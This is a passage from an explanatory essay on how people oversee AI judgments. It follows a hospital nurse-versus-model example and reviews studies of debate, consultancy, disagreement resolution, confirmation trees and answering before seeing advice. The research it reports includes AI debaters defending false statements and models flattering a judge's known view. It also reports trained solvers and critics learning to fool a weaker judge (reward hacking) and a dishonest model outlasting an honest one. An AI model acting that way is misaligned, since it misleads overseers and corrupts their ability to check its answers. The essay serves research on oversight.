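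Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes treating an AI model's statements as hearsay instead. Courts generally don't let witnesses repeat an out-of-court statement to prove that it is true, although there are many exceptions. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) explains that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin would close that gap by extending the definition of hearsay, while still admitting some AI statements. The committee doubts that the existing hearsay rule applies, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and an AI process can't be cross-examined.

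Neither proposal would govern a hospital ward, but the draft note on Rule 707 helps compare the nurse with the model. Under Rule 702, a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, which the nurse can't do. The note begins with a similar demand for AI systems that nobody can explain, but a party can overcome the problem by having an expert describe the system's training and show that its error rate is low. A hospital could give the nurse the same option by applying Alur and colleagues' test to her past worries.

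## Does it help to hear a second model argue the other side?

The hospital could have a second model argue the nurse's side, which it could do better than she can. After the ward's model rates the man stable, the second model argues that he is deteriorating, and the first replies. The doctor on call acts as the judge, reading both cases before deciding whether to come. Both are equally polished, so he can't decide on polish alone, as he might if he were comparing four tidy reasons with the nurse's "he doesn't look right".

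Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Their central claim is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, because the liar has to keep a whole story consistent and an honest opponent needs to show the judge only one flaw in it.

Suppose a debater gives a false total for 1,024 receipts, too many for the judge to add up. The opponent asks for the totals of the first and second halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must be false, and the opponent asks the debater to split a half with a false total in two. After ten rounds, one receipt is left for the judge to read, and the judge has never had to add more than two numbers at a time.

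This works only if the opponent can tell which half is false. Sometimes an opponent is sure that a conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step, a problem debate researchers call an obfuscated argument. The nurse has this problem with the model's four reasons. A second model with only the same chart may not even detect that the conclusion is wrong.

### Early experiments

In most early experiments, judges answered questions about a long story that they couldn't read, or had too little time to read, while the debaters had the full text. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of argument didn't make judges more accurate. Judges did better with longer debates. Julian Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges were right 84% of the time after watching people debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single person argued for one answer. In 2024,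 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and their human judges reached 88%, compared with 60% for people without help. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but a more persuasive consultant made them less accurate.

Hiding the story from judges made debate look more helpful than it was. A judge who hasn't read the story can do little better than guess, so some of the improvement came from seeing the deciding sentences that debaters quoted, not from comparing arguments. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy, but when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone.

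Debate also has an advantage over a consultant whose side is chosen by coin flip, because a debate always includes someone arguing for the right answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges in which any oversight procedure had outperformed a modern leading model that argued for its own answer.

### Debate without a hidden text

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on questions that judges found hard because they didn't know the subject. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies, and analyzed judgments from 507 people. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government funded research into such flights and then concluded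 that they weren't viable.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. In the supersonic debate, the copy defending the false statement argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This argument would seem good to someone who had never heard of Concorde, a supersonic airliner. People chose a statement before and after reading a debate, while a separate group questioned a single consultant instead of reading a debate.

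| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterward | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Started wrong and moved to the right answer | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Started right and moved to the wrong answer | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence beforehand (0–100) | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence afterward (0–100) | 68 | 73 |

The debate group began below 50% accuracy, so even random changes of mind would have helped it somewhat. If the 23 people who changed their answers had been no more likely than the others to start out wrong, the group would have gained about four right answers, but it gained 15. People in the consultancy group became much more confident but no more accurate. However, the groups were small, and the 9-point difference in their final accuracy could be due to chance.

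It is also unclear how much people learned about the subject. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, which Carro and colleagues could not distinguish from guessing.

The highest accuracy came from combining judges' votes. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met, and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence. If two people choose one statement with confidences of 40 and 45 and a third chooses the other with 95, the third person's choice wins. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterward. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%, with only two fewer groups correct. Weighting could help because confident judges were more often right. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61% were right overall,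 compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75. In a separate experiment, discussing the question in small groups after the debate didn't help, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Model judges gained less from the same debates. The larger ones already chose the true statement 85% to 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and that the small models were poor at evaluating the arguments. These results are a reason for caution about having a weaker model judge a stronger one to save time.

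### Better judgment or more caution?

Debate could lower the switch rate whether the model is right or wrong, just as opposing experts made mock jurors doubt both sound and flawed testimony. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) collected enough data to check this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Their 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half skeptical, assessed claims such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The judges could question the debaters or the consultant, and GPT-4o played all of these roles. The share of right answers rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

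Every debate includes a model that argues against the judge's first answer, as do the consultancies in which the consultant disagrees with the judge. The results imply these switch rates:

| | Switched when the opposing model was right | Switched when it was wrong | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 75% | 51% | 24 points |
| Debate | 45% | 15% | 30 points |

Debate made people much harder to persuade in either direction. They kept most of their right answers, but also more than half of their wrong ones. The truth advantage was only 6 points higher than in consultancy, which could easily be chance, so most of debate's benefit seems to have come from making people more cautious.

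Whether caution pays depends on how often the model is right. Let r be the share of disagreements in which it is. With these switch rates, a person's accuracy on disagreements would be

- after hearing only the model: 0.75r + 0.49(1 − r)
- after a debate: 0.45r + 0.85(1 − r).

Hearing only the model and hearing a debate lead to equal accuracy when the model is right in about 54% of its disagreements with the human. In coin-flip consultancies, the consultant was right in only 37% of its disagreements with the judge, so debate led to higher accuracy. In the earlier example, where the nurse is right 70% of the time and the model 90%, the model is right in 79% of their disagreements. In those cases, hearing only the model would give roughly 70% accuracy and a debate 53%, while always following the model would give 79%. The actual rates might differ if people knew that the model was giving its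 honest opinion. Still, a hospital with a very accurate model could lose accuracy by adding a debater.

Generally accurate beliefs didn't protect people from a wrong consultant. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 61% of cases where the consultant argued against it, compared with 39% for skeptical judges. Mainstream judges clearly did better with debate, and their final accuracy was 15 points higher than with consultancy. Among skeptical judges the difference was 5 points, which Rahman and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

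### When the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested a short form of debate in the situation where caution does the most harm. Their 192 participants answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from a model whose recorded answers were right 75% of the time. Before chatting with the model, half of the participants read two arguments it had written, one for each answer.

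People who read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer. Their average shift was equivalent to going from 50% to 74% confidence in it, compared with 50% to 83% for the others. They were more accurate when the model was wrong, and the researchers found no comparable drop in accuracy when it was right. But the model was wrong on only one question in four. Overall, people who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance, and both groups scored below the model's own 75%.

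Online research didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on similar subjects and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. The answers were again right 75% of the time. GPT-4 also wrote questions for half of the participants to investigate. That half got 73% right, and the other half got 74%. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer got 73%.

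Researching a question made people, on average, more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. People who weigh evidence correctly should on average lose confidence in wrong answers as they learn more. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims. In one Lojban question, the two possible translations differed by a single word. Both translated "at the funeral" correctly, so confirming that the model got this phrase right is no evidence for either. A second model could help by pointing to the word the answer depends on.

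Earlier work was more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. They thought strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, longer conversations were associated with worse results. Conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 messages from the person, and those that ended in a wrong answer averaged 5.6. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

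People may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and the model gets 60% right, whether or not she knows the answer. By deferring only when she doesn't know, she gets 40% + 0.6 × 60%, or 76%, without evaluating any arguments. If the model improves to 98%, the same strategy gives 98.8%, so her contribution falls from 16 percentage points to 0.8. The transcripts can't prove this explanation, because hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers. The pattern was also absent from questions about long stories, which people didn't have time to read in full, so they had little knowledge of their own to use.

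### Do models argue worse for what they don't believe?

In the student experiments, human advisors argued poorly for answers they had rejected. If models had the same weakness, debate would favor the honest side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested four models for this weakness. They asked each model several times, in different words, for its view on moral dilemmas and contentious questions, then kept the 145 questions on which the models were consistent. The models debated each other before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

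All four models won more often when they argued for the view they had expressed earlier. But another model, which compared the arguments without knowing who had written them or what the writer believed, preferred those that went against the writer's view, especially for their clarity and relevance. Carro and colleagues offer a possible explanation from research on people, which finds that lies take more effort than the truth and can be more elaborate. They doubt that this explanation applies to models.

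A simpler explanation is that the judge already shared the debaters' opinions. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which model argued for it. A model arguing for a popular view would win even with a weaker argument. Because the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether the judge was right.

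When models in the study could choose a side and learned that the judge leaned against their own view, they often argued for the judge's view instead. The judge also favored whoever spoke second when debaters took turns, so a fair debate should have both sides write each round at the same time.

Even if models argue less well against their beliefs, this would help judges catch lies but not honest mistakes. The ward's model may rate the man stable because everything on his chart supports that view. It would then defend the wrong answer as well as a right one.

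### Resolving the disagreement instead of winning it

Debaters have no reason to admit that the other side is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, instead ask two models to find the right answer together, borrowing from the way mediators help people settle disputes. The procedure applies when the models have independently given different answers:

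1. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the premise, step or smaller question on which the disagreement depends.
2. Each reconsiders how confident it is in the two answers.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They stop if they agree. Otherwise, they repeat the process for up to five turns.
5. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

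Suppose one model calculates that a drug dose is safe and the other calculates that it is twice the limit. They trace the disagreement to the patient's weight, which the first took to be 60 kilograms and the second 60 pounds. A judge who knows no pharmacology can settle it by checking the units on the chart.

Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on 620 expert-level questions, using only those on which exactly one of the two models was right. The table shows averages over two pairs of models and two weak model judges.

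| What the judge had | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| A disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did no better in this test than flipping a coin between the two models' answers, which would have been right 50% of the time. Always following the more accurate model of each pair would have given the right answer 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than disagreement resolution. A hospital that knows how accurate each model has been may therefore do as well without any exchange. Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also depended on the judge, and with stronger judges debate scored about 3 points higher.

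The accuracy formula shows where the procedure can fail. In simplified form, it is

accuracy ≈ T + D × q,

where T is the share of cases in which the models agree on the right answer, D is the share in which they never agree, and q is the judge's chance of choosing correctly in those cases. The remaining cases, in which both models settle on the wrong answer, add nothing. In a debate, neither side can concede, so D is 1 and accuracy depends entirely on the judge.

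In the experiment, the models failed to agree in only about 2% of cases. When they agreed, the judge that Jiang and colleagues examined accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Accuracy was therefore almost the same as T, and in close to 38% of cases a model that started with the right answer must have been persuaded to abandon it. On the hardest questions, one pair of models agreed on a wrong answer about six times in ten. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". It is more dangerous than an open dispute because a judge who sees two models agree has little reason to look further.

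All the judges were models, so the experiment can't show how often people would accept a false agreement. The researchers also assumed that the two models were honest. They expect a dishonest model to harm debate and disagreement resolution about equally, but that may understate the harm to disagreement resolution, their own procedure. A dishonest model could hold its position until its honest partner gave in, whereas in a debate the honest side would still be arguing at the end.

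If the nurse took the place of one of the models, the ward's model might adopt her answer too readily, as models often did when users asserted a different answer. Looking for the crux of their disagreement could still help them. It might be whether the man looks worse than he did that morning, which she can't prove by argument but another person can check at the bedside.

### Debaters that learn to exploit the judge

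The debaters in all these experiments followed instructions. If developers also train debaters on a judge's verdicts, the debaters may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this judge hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker model, the judge. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is similar to RLHF but uses a model instead of a human rater.) In the simple version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic attacking the solution. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

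Without the critic, the solver's score kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy near that peak. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the 2-point gain because developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

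The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every case, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. People may need similar limits on AIs that try to persuade them, since an AI held to human length and speed lost its lead over coached debaters in the political experiments.

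In a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and colleagues found that the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that study could already solve most of the problems when training began. A critic has few real errors to find when most solutions are correct, so inventing some may be its best way to win.

Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that systematic errors by a judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. The argument depends on jurors making different mistakes, because a jury whose members all make the same errors is no more accurate than one juror. If each juror is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. But if a misleading argument lowers each juror's accuracy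 to 40%, those figures fall to 35% and 29%.

The first experimental evidence on such juries comes from the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues. They formed panels of three or seven model judges, told some to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one, and had them discuss a debate after reading it. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority gave in more often when they were right:

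| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 26% | 18% |
| Seven copies of one model | 17% | 9% |
| Three judges drawn from several models | 19% | 26% |
| Seven judges drawn from several models | 11% | 28% |

Larger panels of copies were not reliably more accurate than smaller ones, and forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%. The judges in the mixed panels also played people of different ages and backgrounds, so it's unclear whether the variety of models or of roles made the difference. The copies with false beliefs may also have held out longer because they followed their instructions more closely.

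Human juries may behave differently. The human groups of three did well by voting without discussion. When people discussed a debate in which two models argued opposite sides, their accuracy rose by only 3 points, which could be due to chance. The debaters also had to defend statements that the researchers had chosen. A model trained to win could instead look for claims on which most jurors make the same mistake. On the ward, a panel of doctors who had all read the same chart would share any error caused by information missing from the chart.

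## Should the person and the model judge separately first?

A model's argument can't sway anyone who never hears it. The hospital could collect the nurse's answer and the model's separately and, if they differ, send a second nurse to look at the man without telling her what either answer was. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call this procedure a hybrid confirmation tree. It has three steps:

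1. A person and a model each answer without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the model's answer, decides.

Nobody has to give reasons, so the nurse's inability to explain her worry doesn't count against her.

### How accurate the tree is

On a question with two possible answers, the tree can reach the right one by three routes. Let h again be a person's accuracy and m the model's, and suppose that both people are equally accurate and all errors are independent. Then

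accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh.

The first term is the chance that the first person and the model are both right. The second is the chance that only the first person is right and the second person gives the same answer as her. The third is the chance that only the model is right and the second person gives the same answer as the model. If each person is right 70% of the time and the model 90%, the terms are 63%, 4.9% and 18.9%, which add up to 86.8%. That is better than one person alone (70%) or a majority of three people (78.4%), but worse than the model alone (90%).

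The tree falls short of the model because it uses the model's answer unless both people reject it. With these figures, two people rightly overrule the model in 4.9% of cases and wrongly overrule it in 8.1%. The tree beats the model alone only if

(h / (1 − h))² > m / (1 − m),

which means that the square of a person's odds of being right must exceed the model's odds. People who are right 70% of the time can improve on a model only if its accuracy is below about 84%. To improve on a 90% model, they would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

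*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with majority votes of three people, using data on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrests. The tree was more accurate than the majority votes in all six datasets, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The model alone was more accurate than the tree in all six.

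Majority rule also ignores how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the second nurse thinks the man is stable, then under the tree he waits until the next routine check. But by the same arithmetic, there is still a 10% chance that the first nurse is right, and waking the doctor is worthwhile when that chance is above about 5%. A hospital can correct for this by setting the model to report "deteriorating" at a lower estimated risk. If the threshold is so low that the model reports it for every patient, one worried nurse is enough to wake the doctor.

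### The test against ordinary advice

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary advice, in which a person sees the model's answer and then decides. They used ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Dermatologists judged skin lesions, endoscopists judged growths in the colon, and lay people judged items such as hotel reviews, news headlines and deepfakes.

The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. It needed a tie-breaker in 20% of cases for experienced endoscopists and up to 49% for hotel reviews. In 16 further comparisons, where people had also seen an explanation of the model's answer, the tree was clearly more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51% of the time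 on that task, and a tie-breaker who is nearly guessing loses much of the benefit of a good model.

On average, only the model was right in 21% of cases, and only the person in 13%. The next table shows how often the model's answer won in each situation. Its last column gives the gain from advice, using the earlier formula a·Dm − b·Dh.

| Procedure | Model's answer won when only the model was right (a) | Model's answer won when only the person was right (b) | Gain over the person alone |
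|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 34% | 20% | 4.5 points |
| Confirmation tree | 71% | 53% | 8.0 points |
| Always using the model's answer | 100% | 100% | 8.0 points |

The formula gives the tree a 3.5-point lead over advice. This is a little less than the measured 4.45, probably because the rates are averages over very different datasets.

By this estimate, the tree did no better than copying the model, which requires no second person. The tree would do better than copying if the model were less reliable than everyone thought. If the 21% and 13% were swapped and the other rates stayed the same, copying the model would do 8 points worse than the person alone, and the tree would do about 2 points worse.

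### People who stick to their answers

Advice did worse than the tree mainly because people seldom took it. They rejected wrong answers 80% of the time, but they also rejected right answers 66% of the time. Their truth advantage was 14 percentage points, not much below the tree's equivalent figure of 18.

Berger and colleagues separate two causes using signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Someone who adopted right answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 66% of the time would tell them apart just as well as the people in these datasets, but would be much more willing to accept advice. Under the gain formula, that person would gain 8.2 points, about as much as the tree. The people given advice therefore lost more by being too reluctant to accept it than by being worse than the tree at telling right answers from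 wrong ones.

People also rejected much good advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, which tested advice at different levels of detail, some of it with written explanations. Across all forms of advice, people overrode the model in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The model was right in 75% of trials, so 75% of random overrides would have rejected correct advice.

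People who don't yet have an answer respond differently to AI advice. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who had AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so some must have given up right answers they knew or could have worked out.

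### Why the tree does worse when the model is wrong

When the model was wrong, the tree was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who had received the wrong advice, and about 17 points less often than people working alone. This is despite the fact that nobody in the tree hears the model's argument, which might be expected to give the best protection against a wrong model.

When the person and the model judge separately and a second person breaks ties, a person who is right needs the tie-breaker to agree with her. If people are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the tie-breaker will overrule her in 30% of the cases where she is right and the model disagrees. If she instead gets the model's answer as advice and makes the final decision, she can keep her right answer.

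The rest of the loss comes from shared errors. Tie-breakers sided with the model 71% of the time when it was right but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong, because people and models tend to fail on the same cases. If their errors were independent, the two rates would be equal. A melanoma that looks like a harmless mole, for example, can mislead both the model and most dermatologists. A tie-breaking colleague who has never heard the model's view will then probably overrule the one dermatologist who recognizes the melanoma.

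This is a serious drawback when few people have the relevant knowledge. If only one nurse in four would notice what the man's nurse has noticed, the second nurse will side with the model three times out of four. The second nurse should therefore be at least as experienced as the first, and should examine the man instead of rereading his chart.

The choice of tie-breaker mattered in the five datasets in which the same people had judged cases with and without advice. Berger and colleagues ranked these people by their accuracy without advice. The least accurate third did 17 points better in a tree with a tie-breaker from the top third than they did with advice, but 1 point worse when the tie-breaker came from their own third. By the same comparison, the top third did 5.6 points better with a tie-breaker from their own third and 2.9 points worse with one from the bottom third. These figures probably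 overstate the value of a good tie-breaker, because the researchers ranked people using the same answers they then used in the tree, and some of the top third may just have been lucky on those cases.

Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring, and the tree has no step for checking answers on which the person and the model agree. With a 70% nurse, a 90% model and independent errors, an answer they share is right 95% of the time. If the nurse also misjudged every patient whom the model misjudged, a shared answer would be right 87.5% of the time, which is lower than the model's overall accuracy. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) makes a similar point about panels of models, which can be unanimously wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent. It also cites experiments in which people treated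 related opinions as independent.

### What the test can't settle

Berger and colleagues reconstructed the tree's results by pairing people who had answered alone in earlier studies; no hospital or company ran the tree in this test. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed, which might make her more careful or lead her to guess what the model had answered. In four of the ten datasets, nobody had answered both with and without advice, so the researchers estimated switch rates by comparing different groups.

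The advice was also mostly a label or a probability, which people find easy to ignore. Only the study of news headlines gave people text from a language model, the now very old ChatGPT 3.5, and the tree's 3-point lead in that study could easily be due to chance. Ordinary advice looked poor because people were stubborn, and a persuasive model can overcome that. In the pooled conversations of Jones and colleagues, students switched 81% of the time when the model was right and 71% when it was wrong. If people in the ten datasets had switched that often, they would have gained 7.8 points, almost as much as the tree.

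If the 21% and 13% were reversed, however, those conversations would lose 4.4 points and the tree only 1.9. The tree's results also wouldn't change if a developer made the model more persuasive without making it more accurate.

### Answering before seeing the advice

A simpler procedure needs only one person, who answers before seeing the model's answer and may then change their own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this as one of three ways to make people think before they accept advice. The other two made them wait 30 seconds for the advice or click a button to see it. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

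| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after one of the three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answer overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The measures helped people resist wrong advice, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse when the advice was right, with accuracy falling from about 72% to 67%. The researchers found no significant differences among the three measures, so they can't show that committing to an answer works better than a short wait.

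Professionals can be reluctant to change an answer they have already recorded. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The eight who answered before seeing an AI system's readings changed only about 5% of the answers that the system contradicted, although it was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely than the other 11 to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the system.

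On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the group that answered first was right 94% of the time when the system was right, and the group that saw its readings from the start was right 96% of the time. When the system was wrong, the figures were 66% and 62%. With so few radiologists, these gaps could be due to chance, but they match the pattern in the meal experiment.

Physicians in another trial were more willing to revise. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's view and 82% afterward. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They may have changed more answers because they received a comparison of the two opinions with criticisms of each, rather than a bare label. But physicians who saw the AI's answer first still scored about 9 points higher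 on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The same trial shows that the model has to answer separately too. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but they evidently influenced it anyway. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

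Two further studies of physicians suggest when answering first helps. Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, had physicians think aloud while making diagnoses. Those who received advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate. They processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong than those who saw the advice from the start. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Answering first helped with cases of medium difficulty but could hurt with difficult ones, apparently because the physicians took being contradicted afterwards as a challenge to their professional standing.

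Patients may prefer that the physician assess them before consulting the model. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people read descriptions of medical consultations. Their aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician looked at its output only after assessing the patient independently.

### Several rounds without names

The Delphi method lets people revise their answers without backing down in front of anyone. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed it in the 1950s. Each member of a panel gives an estimate privately. An organizer then sends everyone a summary, such as the median and the range, often with the members' reasons given anonymously, and the members answer again. After a few rounds, the organizer usually takes the median as the panel's answer.

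In an early study, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to reduce US arms production by a given amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 and the final ones from 167 to 360. The narrower range doesn't show that the panel was right, and nobody could check the answer.

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed tests of Delphi panels on questions with checkable answers. The panels were more accurate than a plain average of individual estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, lost in one and tied in two. One explanation is that members who know less move their estimates toward the median between rounds, while those who know more change theirs less. If so, the method works only when the members who change least tend to be right.

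A model could join such a panel. Suppose the nurse puts the man's risk of deteriorating at 30%, two colleagues put it at 20% and 10%, and the model's estimate is 3%. The median is 15%. Nobody knows which estimate came from the model or from the most senior nurse, so neither fluency nor rank can influence the next round. But if the organizer also circulates written reasons, the model's will be the most polished, and their style may reveal which ones are the model's. Running the model three times and counting each answer as a separate member would lower the median to 6.5% without adding new information about the man. Several rounds also take too long for a night shift, so the method is better suited to slower decisions, such as which patients should get extra checks.

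### A record made before the advice

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol that requires accountants to answer first. When an accountant judges, for example, whether a company can stay in business, the software hides the model's output until she has recorded her own conclusion, the main evidence for it and her confidence from 0 to 100. She then sees the model's conclusion with links to its sources. Before signing a final conclusion, she writes down how far she agrees with the model, what evidence only one of them used and where their reasoning differs.

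The proposal came out in November 2026, and nobody has yet shown that it improves accountants' judgments. Huang and colleagues call it an open question whether the first step reduces harmful reliance or strengthens a mistaken first view. Their proposed study couldn't settle this, because every participant would record an estimate first. Researchers would also need a comparison group that sees the model's output from the start.

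Experiments suggest that recording an answer before seeing the model's tends to lower the switch rate, whether the model is right or wrong. This protects people who know something the model doesn't, but it lowers accuracy when the model is usually right in disagreements. Answering first can still raise the truth advantage if it makes people examine the case more closely, as it seems to have done for the physicians who thought aloud.

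Much of the harm comes from asking people to judge a challenge to their own answer. A hospital can instead have the nurse record how worried she is before the model can influence her, with "I'm not sure" as an option, and have someone else settle any disagreement. Once the hospital knows what happened to enough patients, it can use these records to calculate how often she and the model were each right when they disagreed, and it no longer has to give their answers equal weight.

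## Should the person see the model's argument or only its evidence?

When the nurse and the model disagree, a colleague settles it. The hospital could show her everything the model wrote, including its conclusion that the man is stable, or only the chart readings behind that conclusion.

Researchers long hoped that explanations would help people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with crowd workers, who either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Those with an AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short argument for the logic questions.

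On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone, and those who also saw highlighted phrases reached 88%. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there and learned to rely on it less.

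Explanations had looked better in earlier studies because those studies used AI systems that were much more accurate than people, so anything that made people defer to the AI more would have raised their scores. In one study on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, people with the AI's help 75% and the AI alone 87%.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied a task that developers face when they train models. People had to decide whether sentences from a chatbot's replies were accurate. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini and used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the truth. They also built a fact-checking model that worked in five steps:

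1. It split the sentence into separate claims.
2. It searched the web for pages that supported or contradicted each claim.
3. It selected word-for-word quotes from those pages.
4. It explained what the quotes showed about each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and used its most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave this verdict.

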